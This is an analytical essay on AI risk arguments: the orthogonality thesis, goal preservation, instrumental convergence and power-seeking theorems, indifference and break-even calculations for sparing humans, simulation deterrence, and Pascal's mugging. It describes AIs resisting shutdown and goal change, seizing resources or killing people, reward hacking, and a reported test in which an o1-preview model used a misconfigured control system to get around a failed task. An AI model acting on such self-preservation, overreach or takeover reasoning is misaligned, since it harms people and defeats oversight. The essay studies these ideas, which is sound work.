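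Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with his general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. On the usual account, a chess computer becomes dangerous when it looks beyond the board and realizes that it needs electricity and that people might turn it off. They ask why a machine that can work this out would never ask whether winning matters.

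Their main illustration is "AlphaGo+++", a vastly improved version of the program AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Those who fear such a machine allow it the thoughts that it can't win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They don't seem to allow it the thought that some things are more important than its winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this line arbitrary. They see four ways to defend it:

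- Intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals.
- They can, but would not.
- They would reflect, but would never revise their goals.
- They would revise their goals, but would not act on the new ones.

All four seem to them to conflict with the fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

Häggström relies mainly on the third of the four possibilities. He rejects the first because a superintelligence can by definition do whatever humans can, and the fourth because it is a contradiction in terms. On the second, he expects a superintelligence to think often about its instrumental goals. He leaves open how often it would examine its final goal, but expects it to revise that goal only rarely. An AI that wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips needs a standard for "better", and its current standard is the number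 of paperclips.

In discussing the Go example, Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes an agent less able to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. The Go machine can consider the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, but this is also false by the machine's own utility function. If someone gives the claim a meaning that doesn't depend on the machine's goal, such as that killing all humans would lead to more violations of the Ten Commandments, the machine can agree and carry on, because it cares about Go and not about the Ten Commandments.

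This seems a good answer to the idea that an intelligent machine must notice its goal is worthless and drop it. It is less convincing as a description of every general intelligence, because people appear to change even their deepest aims through reflection, and Häggström grants that humans may have no final goals at all.

The philosopher Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* offers two explanations of why a superintelligence might differ from humans in this respect. The first is that human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise either. Hunger strikers are a difficult case for this explanation. The second is that training may fix an AI's final goals independently of its reasoning, while human final goals may not be fixed this way. Whether training does this would depend on how engineers built the AI.

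### Why an agent judges a new goal by its old one

As mentioned earlier, an agent judges a proposed change of goal by its current goal. If U is a maximizer's present utility function, it compares

EU(keep U) with EU(replace U)

and calculates both with U, because U is the only utility function it has when it decides. If the paperclip maximizer considers valuing ecosystems instead, the good that it would then do for them doesn't enter the comparison, even if it forecasts that good perfectly.

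The same reasoning protects admirable goals. Arbital gives the example of Gandhi being offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he foresees that the pill would lead to more murders, and he doesn't want people to die. He would be content with the murders after taking the pill, but that doesn't persuade him to take it.

Sometimes the comparison favours changing the goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The maximizer agrees, since this leads to more paperclips. It can't just pretend, because the captor can read its source code. Häggström notes that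 the example works on both classical versions of decision theory, but seems to fail on functional decision theory, a newer and controversial theory whose supporters hope it will protect agents against this kind of blackmail. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which he wrote with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, describes many other cases in which strategic considerations lead a superintelligent AI to rewrite its goals.

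Bostrom lists four kinds of exception. An AI might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it enough to make deals. It might change its goals because other agents have preferences about them. It might already have a final goal about its own motives, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. And it might delete a part of its utility function that takes a lot of storage and will almost never make a difference.

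In all these cases, changing its goals would serve the goals the AI has now. Learning that people think paperclips are worthless would not be enough to make it change, but people could give it a reason to if they could offer or threaten something and check what it valued afterwards.

### Beliefs that motivate by themselves

The argument so far depends on the Humean assumption that a discovery can motivate an AI only through a goal it already has. The "besire" theorists would disagree. John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology, has discussed a similar challenge to the orthogonality thesis, which he calls the "motivating belief objection". If greater intelligence brings more beliefs that motivate on their own, a sufficiently intelligent AI might be unable to keep a worthless goal.

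Häggström names three conditions that must all hold for morality to work in this way. There must be objective moral truths (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them (which he calls moral cognitivism), and any such agent that knows them must act on them (moral internalism). He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds, but admits that if it does, most of his reasoning about paperclip maximizers fails.

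The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the maximizer couldn't work out that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that an AI that did so never had making paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. He concedes that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which the Tall Order would make impossible.

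Support among specialists for combining moral realism with moral internalism is limited. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of those working on the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% favoured moral internalism and 45% the opposing view, externalism. If the views on realism and internalism were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably smaller.

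He also argues that even a strong form of internalism gives little protection, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction of how a machine will behave. Strong internalists usually accept that there can be amoralists, people who could teach moral philosophy but feel no motivation to act on it. They deny only that an amoralist who says "killing is wrong" is sincerely making a moral judgement. If a superintelligence said the same words and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists could say that it hadn't really judged killing to be wrong, but it would be just as dangerous.

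Someone who thinks moral beliefs motivate action could predict that any mind that fully grasps what is right will be moved by it. Arbital observes that the orthogonality thesis contradicts this view. One could defend the view by denying that a paperclip maximizer "truly understands" morality, even if it perfectly predicts what humans will say about right and wrong. But this defense is a choice about how to use the word "understands", and it doesn't make the machine any less powerful.

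Bostrom gives three ways his thesis could still hold even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. An AI might have a standing desire strong enough to override those beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. Or its design might be so alien that nothing in it corresponded to human beliefs and desires. The first is perhaps the most plausible, since people often believe that something is wrong, feel some reluctance, and do it anyway because they want something else more.

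### Does learning rule out worthless goals?

The process that makes an agent intelligent might also keep it from having a worthless goal, even if such an agent is possible in principle. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it separates intelligence completely from values. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved in living things, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. If training shapes AIs in a similar way, it might select against pointless goals as it builds their abilities.

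Dung discusses a related suggestion from the philosopher Peter Railton, who thinks that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to morally relevant facts may develop together, and points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If so, engineers might be unable to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its general ability to solve problems. Dung replies that this concerns skill at moral thinking, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about final goals. An AI could write excellent papers on ethics and have no wish to follow their conclusions. Refuting the thesis would require showing that an agent needs certain final goals to learn certain abilities.

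Dung finds some evidence against this in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximize a numerical reward that its designers specify. Engineers can train systems to maximize almost any reward that isn't too rare to learn from. Programs trained on video games have found ways to collect reward without playing as intended, for example by moving in circles indefinitely. This behaviour is skilful but achieves nothing the designers wanted. If the reward determines a system's final goal, as he suggests it does on a modest definition of "goal", then a capable system can have a worthless goal.

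Video games are a narrow test, though. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks whatever reward it was trained on. If it couldn't, general ability would limit the goals an AI might have. He adds that it is harder to say what would count as the final goal of a system trained by other methods.

The comparison with evolution also supports less than it seems to. Evolution favours values that help organisms survive and reproduce, and training favours whatever earns a high score. Both processes tend to eliminate goals that lead to poor performance, but a goal can be worthless to people without making performance worse. Arbital points out that a paperclip maximizer doesn't need to value science for its own sake to do good research. It only has to see that the results will help it make paperclips later. Such a machine could score well on scientific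 tasks, and the score would not reveal why it was doing them.

### What a fixed utility function takes for granted

If we assume that an AI's utility function is fixed, we set aside every process that could change it in the scenario, including reflection, moral discovery, further training and bargaining. A machine that values only paperclips can then know that they are worthless to everyone else and keep making them. But because this is only an assumption, it isn't an argument against Müller and Cannon, who think that a general intelligence might not have a fixed goal in the first place.

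An AI can change what it pursues while its utility function stays fixed. The deferential nanny AI abandons the drip when its programmers protest, without any change to its utility function. An AI that makes paperclips only until it finds a worthier aim could also follow one fixed function, if that function specified what "worthier" meant. What such an AI does on learning that paperclips are worthless depends on whether its designers gave that fact any weight in the function.

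Without the assumption, an AI might revise its goals, and the question is which goals it would end up with. Häggström credits the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong with observing that the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order are opposite extremes on this question. If the orthogonality thesis is right, an AI could settle on almost any goal, and if the Tall Order holds, every sufficiently intelligent AI settles on the same one. The truth might lie in between, with a limited set of goals that survive reflection, some of them worthless or harmful by human standards. Designers would then have to find out which starting goals lead to which final ones, and choose a starting goal that leads to a good one.

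## Why would an AI harm people if harming them is not its goal?

An AI whose final goal has nothing to do with people could still harm them as a means or as a side effect. Harm is a means if the harm itself helps the AI reach its goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad quotes Russell's example of a superintelligence that looks for a cure for cancer by giving tumours to every living person, because testing millions of compounds on them is the fastest way to find a cure. Harm is a side effect if it results from something the AI does for another reason. For example, an AI that demolishes a village to reach iron ore would do the same if the village were empty.

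The difference affects whether people could protect themselves by leaving. The mining AI has no reason to follow villagers who leave, but the medical AI would have a reason to bring back people who escaped its trials. Neither AI sees any point in the suffering itself, but the harm is not strictly pointless in either case.

### The argument from indifference

In *Instrumental Divergence*, which uses decision theory to test common claims about what an AI would want, Gallow repeats Yudkowsky's remark that an AI need not love or hate you, but you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The argument behind this remark concerns an AI powerful enough to do as it likes with humanity and indifferent to human survival. Such an AI could use the matter and energy in people, animals and plants, as well as the land people occupy and the sunlight they depend on. If it can gain more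 from these resources than it uses to collect them, taking them raises its expected utility.

An AI seeking raw materials could mine both the Earth and the asteroids. Some people object that it could mine asteroids instead, since the Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, but having plenty of material elsewhere gives it no reason to leave anything here. It could also kill everyone without touching the planet. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze. Some people who find this far-fetched worry more about ordinary industry, since an AI building factories as fast as possible could ruin the climate long before it finished a Dyson sphere.

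The AI might also kill people to prevent them from interfering. People who have built one superintelligence could build another whose goals conflict with the first one's. Critics answer that a superintelligence could instead assign several AI guards to every person, using very few resources. Defenders of the argument think that killing people would be easier than building a surveillance system that clever people could never evade.

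Humans keep some animals they no longer need. The number of horses fell steeply after cars arrived, and many of those that remain are alive because people enjoy having them around. Similarly, an AI might keep humans if it preferred them to whatever it could make from the same materials. The argument from indifference therefore shows only that an AI would kill everyone if it gave human survival no weight and gained anything from the killing. Showing that a real AI would be this indifferent requires a separate argument.

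### The break-even condition

Let 1 be the most value the AI could attain from its main goal if it ignored people. Let c be the share of that value it would lose by sparing them, and let w be the weight it puts on human survival, measured on the same scale. Then

EU(kill) = 1

EU(spare) = 1 − c + w

and the gain from the harm is

G = c − w

The AI spares people if w is greater than c, and kills them if c is greater than w. Its overall wealth matters only through its effect on c.

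Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* gives a figure for the cost of leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere so that sunlight could still reach the Earth. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius r at distance d, so the share of sunlight it receives is

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²

Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and is about 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to spare that light with asking the businessman Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to pay, but that doesn't give him a reason to.

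Suppose for now that the AI's attainable value is proportional to the sunlight it collects, so that c is 4.5 parts in ten billion. If w is zero, G is positive and the AI closes the gap. But a w of one in a billion, or ten parts in ten billion, makes G negative, so the AI leaves the gap open and everyone survives, even though so small a weight would be unnoticeable in almost any other decision.

Reducing what an AI would lose by sparing people doesn't help if it places no value on them. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone alive. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, but an AI with no concern for people would still have a use for it. The Earth receives 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. If an AI expected to collect the light of a billion similar stars, the Earth's share would be a billion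 times smaller as a fraction of its total.

Other losses could be larger. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, considers what an AI would lose if protecting people slowed its expansion into space. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. Matolcsi thinks the loss could be up to one hundred-millionth per year if expanding alien civilizations were also claiming territory. The AI could lose even more through human interference. If leaving people alive carried a one-in-a-million chance that they would deprive the AI of everything, c would be at least one in a million.

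| Cost of sparing people | Approximate size of c | Would a w of one in a billion be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the Earth its sunlight | 4.5 in ten billion | Yes |
| A year's delay, with no rival aliens | 2 in ten billion | Yes |
| A year's delay, with rival aliens | Up to 1 in a hundred million | Perhaps not |
| A one-in-a-million risk of losing everything | 1 in a million | No |

The AI could reduce the risk by guarding people. If it used a trillionth of its resources on guards, and this cut the risk to one in ten billion, the total loss from sunlight, guards and remaining risk would be about 5.5 parts in ten billion. A weight of one in a billion would again be enough to outweigh that loss.

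Sparing people would probably set an AI back most while it was still weak, because it would control few resources outside the Earth and people would have a real chance of stopping it. If several AIs were competing, one that delayed by a few days to spare people might also lose a large part of its eventual share, even though the AIs as a group would lose almost nothing. An AI might therefore kill people early on, even if sparing them later would have required it to give up very little.

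### A small amount of concern

Some AI safety researchers think the argument from indifference gives too much weight to resources. They estimate that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the total resources. If that is right, even a tiny preference about people would matter more. A trillionth of the world's income is roughly $100 a year, and humans spend more than that on preserving landscapes, respecting gods they don't believe in and many other things they care about only slightly. An AI's preferences might be just as varied. Few theories of how an AI acquires its preferences would justify confidence that it would have exactly zero concern for the civilization that built it.

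Supporters of this view don't conclude that people would be safe. Matolcsi endorses another writer's estimate that an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. An AI could kill them while fighting for control, or because it wants something incompatible with their survival. It could also dislike them slightly. In that case w would be negative, and the AI would kill them even if sparing them didn't hinder its other goals.

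Yudkowsky has a different objection. If Arnault gave $77 to one cause after another, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion causes, and there are far more possible causes than that. Similarly, an AI that cared slightly about a great many things might not care about humans. But humans would have built the AI, trained it on their writing and probably talked to it every day, so it seems more likely to have some preference about them than about an arbitrary arrangement of atoms. This preference might still be for the wrong thing. An AI that enjoyed conversation, for instance, could replace people with machines that were better at it. So w keeps people alive only if it applies to the people who already exist, and still does once the AI can make substitutes.

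Thorstad thinks current language models give some grounds for optimism. He chose GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available, and asked what it would do as a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused, saying that the aim was to save lives. The model evidently recognized that people who ask for a cure wouldn't accept every means of finding one. But this is weak evidence about what an AI cares about because, as Bensinger argued, an AI can know what people want and not care.

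Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI with nation-states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy their competitors, since they may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people in other countries. The comparison supports the view that an agent can want power and still want other things. It is less useful for estimating c, since states also hold back because their rivals can retaliate, and a superintelligence might have little to fear from people.

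### Trade

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive if they had something to trade. Economists since David Ricardo have argued that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each makes 30 hotdogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, each ends up with the same food, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

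The trade calculation assumes that Sylvania continues to exist, but Freedonia might do better still by seizing Sylvania's land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the hay they ate. Trade would protect people only if what they produced with their share of sunlight and land were worth more to the AI than what it could produce with the same resources. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if this were true of a superintelligence.

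If t is the net value to the AI of trading with people, measured on the same scale as w, the AI spares people when w + t is greater than c. t might be large while the AI still depended on human workers to run its power stations, but it would shrink as the AI built machines to replace them. Trade could therefore protect people while they could most easily interfere, but not once the AI no longer needed their labour.

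### Sparing people for fear of being in a simulation

Matolcsi proposes a way to give an AI a reason to spare people even if w and t are both zero. Suppose that humanity, or a civilization much like it, builds a superintelligence that shares its values and settles a large part of the universe. It could then run many simulations of societies about to build advanced AI. If an AI took over one of these societies but left the people alive and free, the simulators would give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harmed them, it would get at most a server to run on. An AI that had just taken over a world would have to consider whether it was in one of these simulations.

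Let p be the probability that it is. Sparing people costs the AI one planet if its world is real, and gains it ten if its world is a simulation. If it values every planet equally, it does better by sparing them when

10p > 1 − p

which is true when p is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the simulators offered R planets, the threshold would be 1/(R + 1).

To earn the reward, the AI would have to alter its own code so that it could never harm the people on Earth, and do this before it became intelligent enough to find out whether its world was real. It could then conquer the rest of the universe. As its simulated territory grew, it would become more confident that it wasn't in a simulation, but by then it could no longer undo the change.

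The first of Soares's three objections is that humanity's chance of ever building a well-intentioned superintelligence may be minuscule. If success required 75 coin tosses to come up heads, the chance would be about 1 in 4 × 10²², and the few civilizations that succeeded couldn't give up even one star for those that failed. Matolcsi sees no reason to think the odds are so poor. He adds that the successful civilizations needn't have started from humanity's present position (they could have diverged from its history 200 years ago, for example) and that they could run more simulations to make up for their rarity.

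The second objection is that the survivors wouldn't know what to offer, since one AI might want paperclips and another might want giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi replies that the survivors could watch what each simulated AI tried to do and base their offer on that. Finally, Soares doubts that the survivors would want to use their resources this way. Matolcsi answers that not everyone would have to agree, and that he would contribute from his own share.

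*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, another page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that an AI has no particular reason to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans rather than the opposite. Suppose the AI sees a 20% chance that it is in a simulation that gives it ten planets for sparing people, a 15% chance that it is in one that gives it ten planets for killing them, and a 65% chance that it is in neither, in which case sparing them loses it one planet. On average, sparing them gains it 2 planets from the first possibility but loses 1.5 from the second and 0.65 from the third. That is a net loss of 0.15 planets, even though 20% is well above the 1 in 11 chance at which sparing people would break even if no simulators rewarded killing them.

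Matolcsi thinks kind simulators are a more natural hypothesis than cruel ones, because a successful human civilization would have an obvious reason to simulate its own past. He hopes his essay will serve as evidence, since an AI that reads it will learn that some humans want to make the offer. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the two possibilities cancel out exactly, but it depends on how an AI would weigh speculative hypotheses, which nobody knows much about.

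The supplement also gives a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would be fooled by a simulation. If the AI made a brilliant stock trade, for instance, a billion human trades might follow within a day, and the effects of superhuman trading on so many people would be hard to fake. But this point mainly concerns simulations that AI companies might build today, whereas Matolcsi's simulators would be superintelligent and could interfere with the AI's senses and even its reasoning.

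Matolcsi lists other ways the plan could fail. The AI might not take the idea of simulations seriously, or it might want something the simulators would find immoral to provide. It might also kill a great many people while taking over, because moving quickly would improve its chance of winning the whole universe if its world was real, and ten planets would not make up for losing that.

### Would most goals lead an AI to seek power?

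The AI discussed so far wants as many resources as it can get, but many goals don't seem to require this. Gallow imagines an AI that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Taking over the world first would delay the delivery.

Yudkowsky answers that companies won't be content with easygoing AIs. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider this a failure and build another. He also describes a test of OpenAI's o1-preview model. Testers asked the model to break into a piece of software, but the software had failed to start. The model looked around the network, found a misconfigured control system and used it to start a new copy of the software with an instruction to print the secret the model was meant to steal. Yudkowsky argues that training an AI to solve hard problems also trains it to be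 persistent. But an AI could be persistent at a set task without seeking unlimited resources. To argue that it would seek them, he relies on a further conjecture, that an AI with a complicated mixture of goals will probably have at least one that it could always advance a little further with more energy.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that very different final goals call for many of the same instrumental goals. Bostrom's list of these includes staying alive, keeping one's goals, improving one's abilities and acquiring resources. Even the less alarming items are disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal,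 and that the existing accounts don't support the conclusion that AI would be dangerous.

Gallow points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad adds that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In the terms used above, if resources are useful to an AI, then c is positive, but the AI would destroy humanity to get them only if w is also smaller than c.

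Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states and a set of actions that move the agent between them with known probabilities. A reward function gives each state a number. The agent follows an optimal policy, meaning no other plan would earn it more reward over time.

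Suppose an AI agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, in room A or in room B. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in two of them, and one of the rooms does in the other four, so staying on is optimal in most assignments. With 999 rooms and a different reward for each state, being switched off would be best in only one assignment in a thousand.

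Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Swapping any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way produces a set of reward functions. If the possibilities that one action leaves open include a relabelled copy of those that another leaves open, then, under certain conditions on the environment, at least as many functions in the set favour the first action as favour the second. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid immediate death, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

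They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, V* is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve a range of goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has power 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

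Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. They say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power means disempowering anyone else. They also acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and that designers don't choose reward functions at random.

Thorstad argues that an AI acts on the reward function it has, and that the number of versions with rewards swapped between outcomes that would make it dangerous doesn't show how easily it could have had one of them. He uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he came close to being one. If there were more crimes to choose from, more swaps would favour crime, but he still wouldn't have come any closer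 to being a robber.

He also describes a variation in which engineers replace the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the AI can never leave. If Dreamland had 2,000 states in which the AI could settle and count sheep, and there were still 999 rooms outside, about two thirds of the reward assignments would make Dreamland the best choice. If the theorem predicts what AIs will do, engineers could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if a sensible AI would regard counting sheep there as much the same as being switched off, counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. This seems a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast. It doesn't show that training will give AIs safe goals, a question the theorem doesn't address.

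Gallow draws an AI's desires at random differently, by giving a separate random value to each complete way the world could turn out, including how the AI behaves along the way. An AI that wants to calculate the digits of π might then dislike interrupting its work to seize resources. Gallow proves that in a single choice between two actions, random desires are equally likely to favour either one, whatever the actions are. With three actions, each has at least a 25% chance of being the AI's choice. A 50% chance that an AI would destroy humanity would be alarming, but here that figure reflects complete ignorance of what the AI wants, not a general tendency to seek power.

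Gallow does find that random desires are somewhat biased towards actions that leave less to chance, preserve the AI's desires, or allow more choices later. None of these is a bias towards survival or resources as such. An unusual and disruptive AI might even leave less to chance by destroying itself. Thorstad also reports Gallow's argument that killing people could close off options, because the AI would have fewer agents to interact with.

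Christian Tarsney replies to both critics in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, modeling agents that maximize expected utility and whose utility functions over final outcomes are random. He counts one position as more powerful than another if it offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other offers, plus others. Such an agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position extends the range of distributions in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

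Real choices rarely fit this pattern, because almost every action rules out something that another would have allowed. Tarsney proves that no notion of power of this kind can rank all the options an agent might face, so knowing that power is useful often won't help predict what an AI will do. He thinks the prediction becomes more reliable when an AI has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, since an agent that could bring about anything would give up almost nothing by taking that position. The argument for seeking such power is similar whether an AI wants to make paperclips or protect people, though an AI that wanted to protect people would regard any deaths along the way as bad.

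## Can a very high value outweigh near-certainty that the harm achieves nothing?

An AI that maximizes expected utility can choose to harm people even when it has almost no chance of gaining anything, as long as the possible gain is large enough. Philosophers call it *fanaticism* when a tiny probability of enormous value outweighs a near-certain loss.

### A one-in-a-trillion chance

Suppose that an AI could poison a city's reservoir for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize worth 10¹⁵ units of utility. It cares about the people who would die, and counts their deaths as a certain loss of 100 units. If leaving the reservoir alone is worth 0, the gain from the harm is

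G = 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁵ − 100 = 1,000 − 100 = 900

The AI poisons the reservoir, although it is 99.9999999999% sure that the deaths will achieve nothing. It would do the same whenever the probability that they achieve something was above 100/10¹⁵, or one in ten trillion. If it cared a thousand times as much about the victims, it would refuse, but if the prize were also a thousand times as large, it would poison the reservoir.

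Accurate forecasts don't prevent this, because the AI has made no forecasting mistake. If it is well calibrated, about one in a trillion gambles like this will succeed. An AI that took one every day would wait 2.7 billion years, on average, for its first success, and none of the failures would surprise it. New evidence would stop it only if it pushed the probability below one in ten trillion.

A common argument for maximizing expected utility is that it gives better results in the long run. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, explains that as an agent makes more independent risky choices, maximizing becomes almost certain to do better than any given alternative. For the reservoir gamble, the long run would have to include trillions of choices, so this argument gives an AI that faces the choice once little reason to maximize.

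Tarsney also distinguishes two views of what the utilities mean. On one view, they only represent how an agent already ranks its gambles, so an AI that left the reservoir alone would show that it didn't value the prize at 10¹⁵. On the other, the agent starts with values and then maximizes their expectation. The second view fits an AI whose engineers write "count the paperclips" into its utility function. The count has no upper limit, so however much this AI would lose by doing harm, some number of paperclips would make a one-in-a-trillion chance worth it.

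### Pascal's Mugging

Yudkowsky (2007) wrote the best-known example of the problem, *Pascal's Mugging*, with AI in mind. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to create and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

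Most people would dismiss the threat. Yudkowsky asked what an AI would do if it calculated its probabilities by an approximation to Solomonoff induction. This idealized forecasting method gives a hypothesis a lower starting probability if the shortest computer program that describes it is longer. A very short program can describe 3^^^^3, so the number of people threatened does little to lower the threat's probability. Suppose the AI gave the threat a probability written as a decimal point, as many zeros as the Bible has letters, and a 1. Multiplying this by 3^^^^3 would still give practically 3^^^^3.

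Readers objected that paying the mugger might be just as likely to kill those people as refusing, so the two possibilities would cancel out. Another reader answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Yudkowsky had already pointed out that the cancellation would have to be exact, because any difference in probability, multiplied by 3^^^^3, would override everything else the AI cared about, including the Earth. He considered assigning lower probabilities to hypotheses that need a lot of computation. But an AI that reasoned this way might conclude that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computation than real galaxies. This would avoid the mugging by making the AI's forecasts worse. Yudkowsky said he had no satisfactory solution.

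In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) tells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magic powers and promises to repay him with 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will keep his promise. The expected gain is 100 happy days for the loss of one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

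Pascal had earlier turned down an offer of 2,000 times his money because he thought large repayments were much less likely than small ones. If an agent's probabilities always fell at least as fast as the prizes grew, raising the prize would never make an offer more attractive. The claim to magic powers avoids this limit, because anyone able to grant a quadrillion happy days could probably grant a thousand quadrillion. An agent can also be well calibrated without its probabilities falling that fast, because calibration doesn't depend on what the events are worth.

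Plausible facts about the future can supply a large enough prize without any magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a later dialogue, a stranger asks for a pint of beer by appealing to such facts and to realistic probabilities that everyday actions will affect the long-term future. Tarsney cites an estimate by Bostrom that civilization might eventually support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. An AI that wanted as many good lives as possible would value a 10⁻³⁰ chance of securing them as highly as 10²² lives for certain, which is more than a trillion times the number of people alive today. Its motive would be something like benevolence, but it would kill everyone now living for that chance.

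Unlikely possibilities can also give an AI reason to spare people, as in Matolcsi's suggestion that it might do so in case it is in a simulation. Which possibility matters more to the AI's decision depends on tiny differences in probability that nobody could check by experiment.

### An AI that keeps counting

A small prize can be enough. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI that must make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it might still have miscounted or be relying on false memories, so it always has something to gain by checking again. *Superintelligence 12*, an online summary of the chapter, gives the same example with ten paperclips. Bostrom calls the result "infrastructure profusion", meaning that an AI turns most of the available resources into infrastructure for its goal, at humanity's expense.

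Let success be worth 1 and failure 0, and suppose that after every harmless check the AI still sees a 10⁻⁹ chance that it has miscounted. By using every resource on Earth it could reduce this to 10⁻¹⁰. If w is again the weight it puts on human survival, the gain from the harm is

G = (10⁻⁹ − 10⁻¹⁰) − w = 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ − w

If w is zero, the AI takes the Earth apart to recount its paperclips, even though it is 99.9999999% sure the count is right. If w is one millionth, the loss is about 1,100 times the gain, so the AI stops.

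Before people are taken into account, this AI's utility is bounded between 0 and 1. The bound limits how much the AI can gain by recounting, because removing a doubt can't add more utility than the probability of that doubt. Any w above 10⁻⁹ would therefore be enough here. But the bound doesn't give people any weight, and if they have none, even a gain of 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ is enough reason for the AI to kill them.

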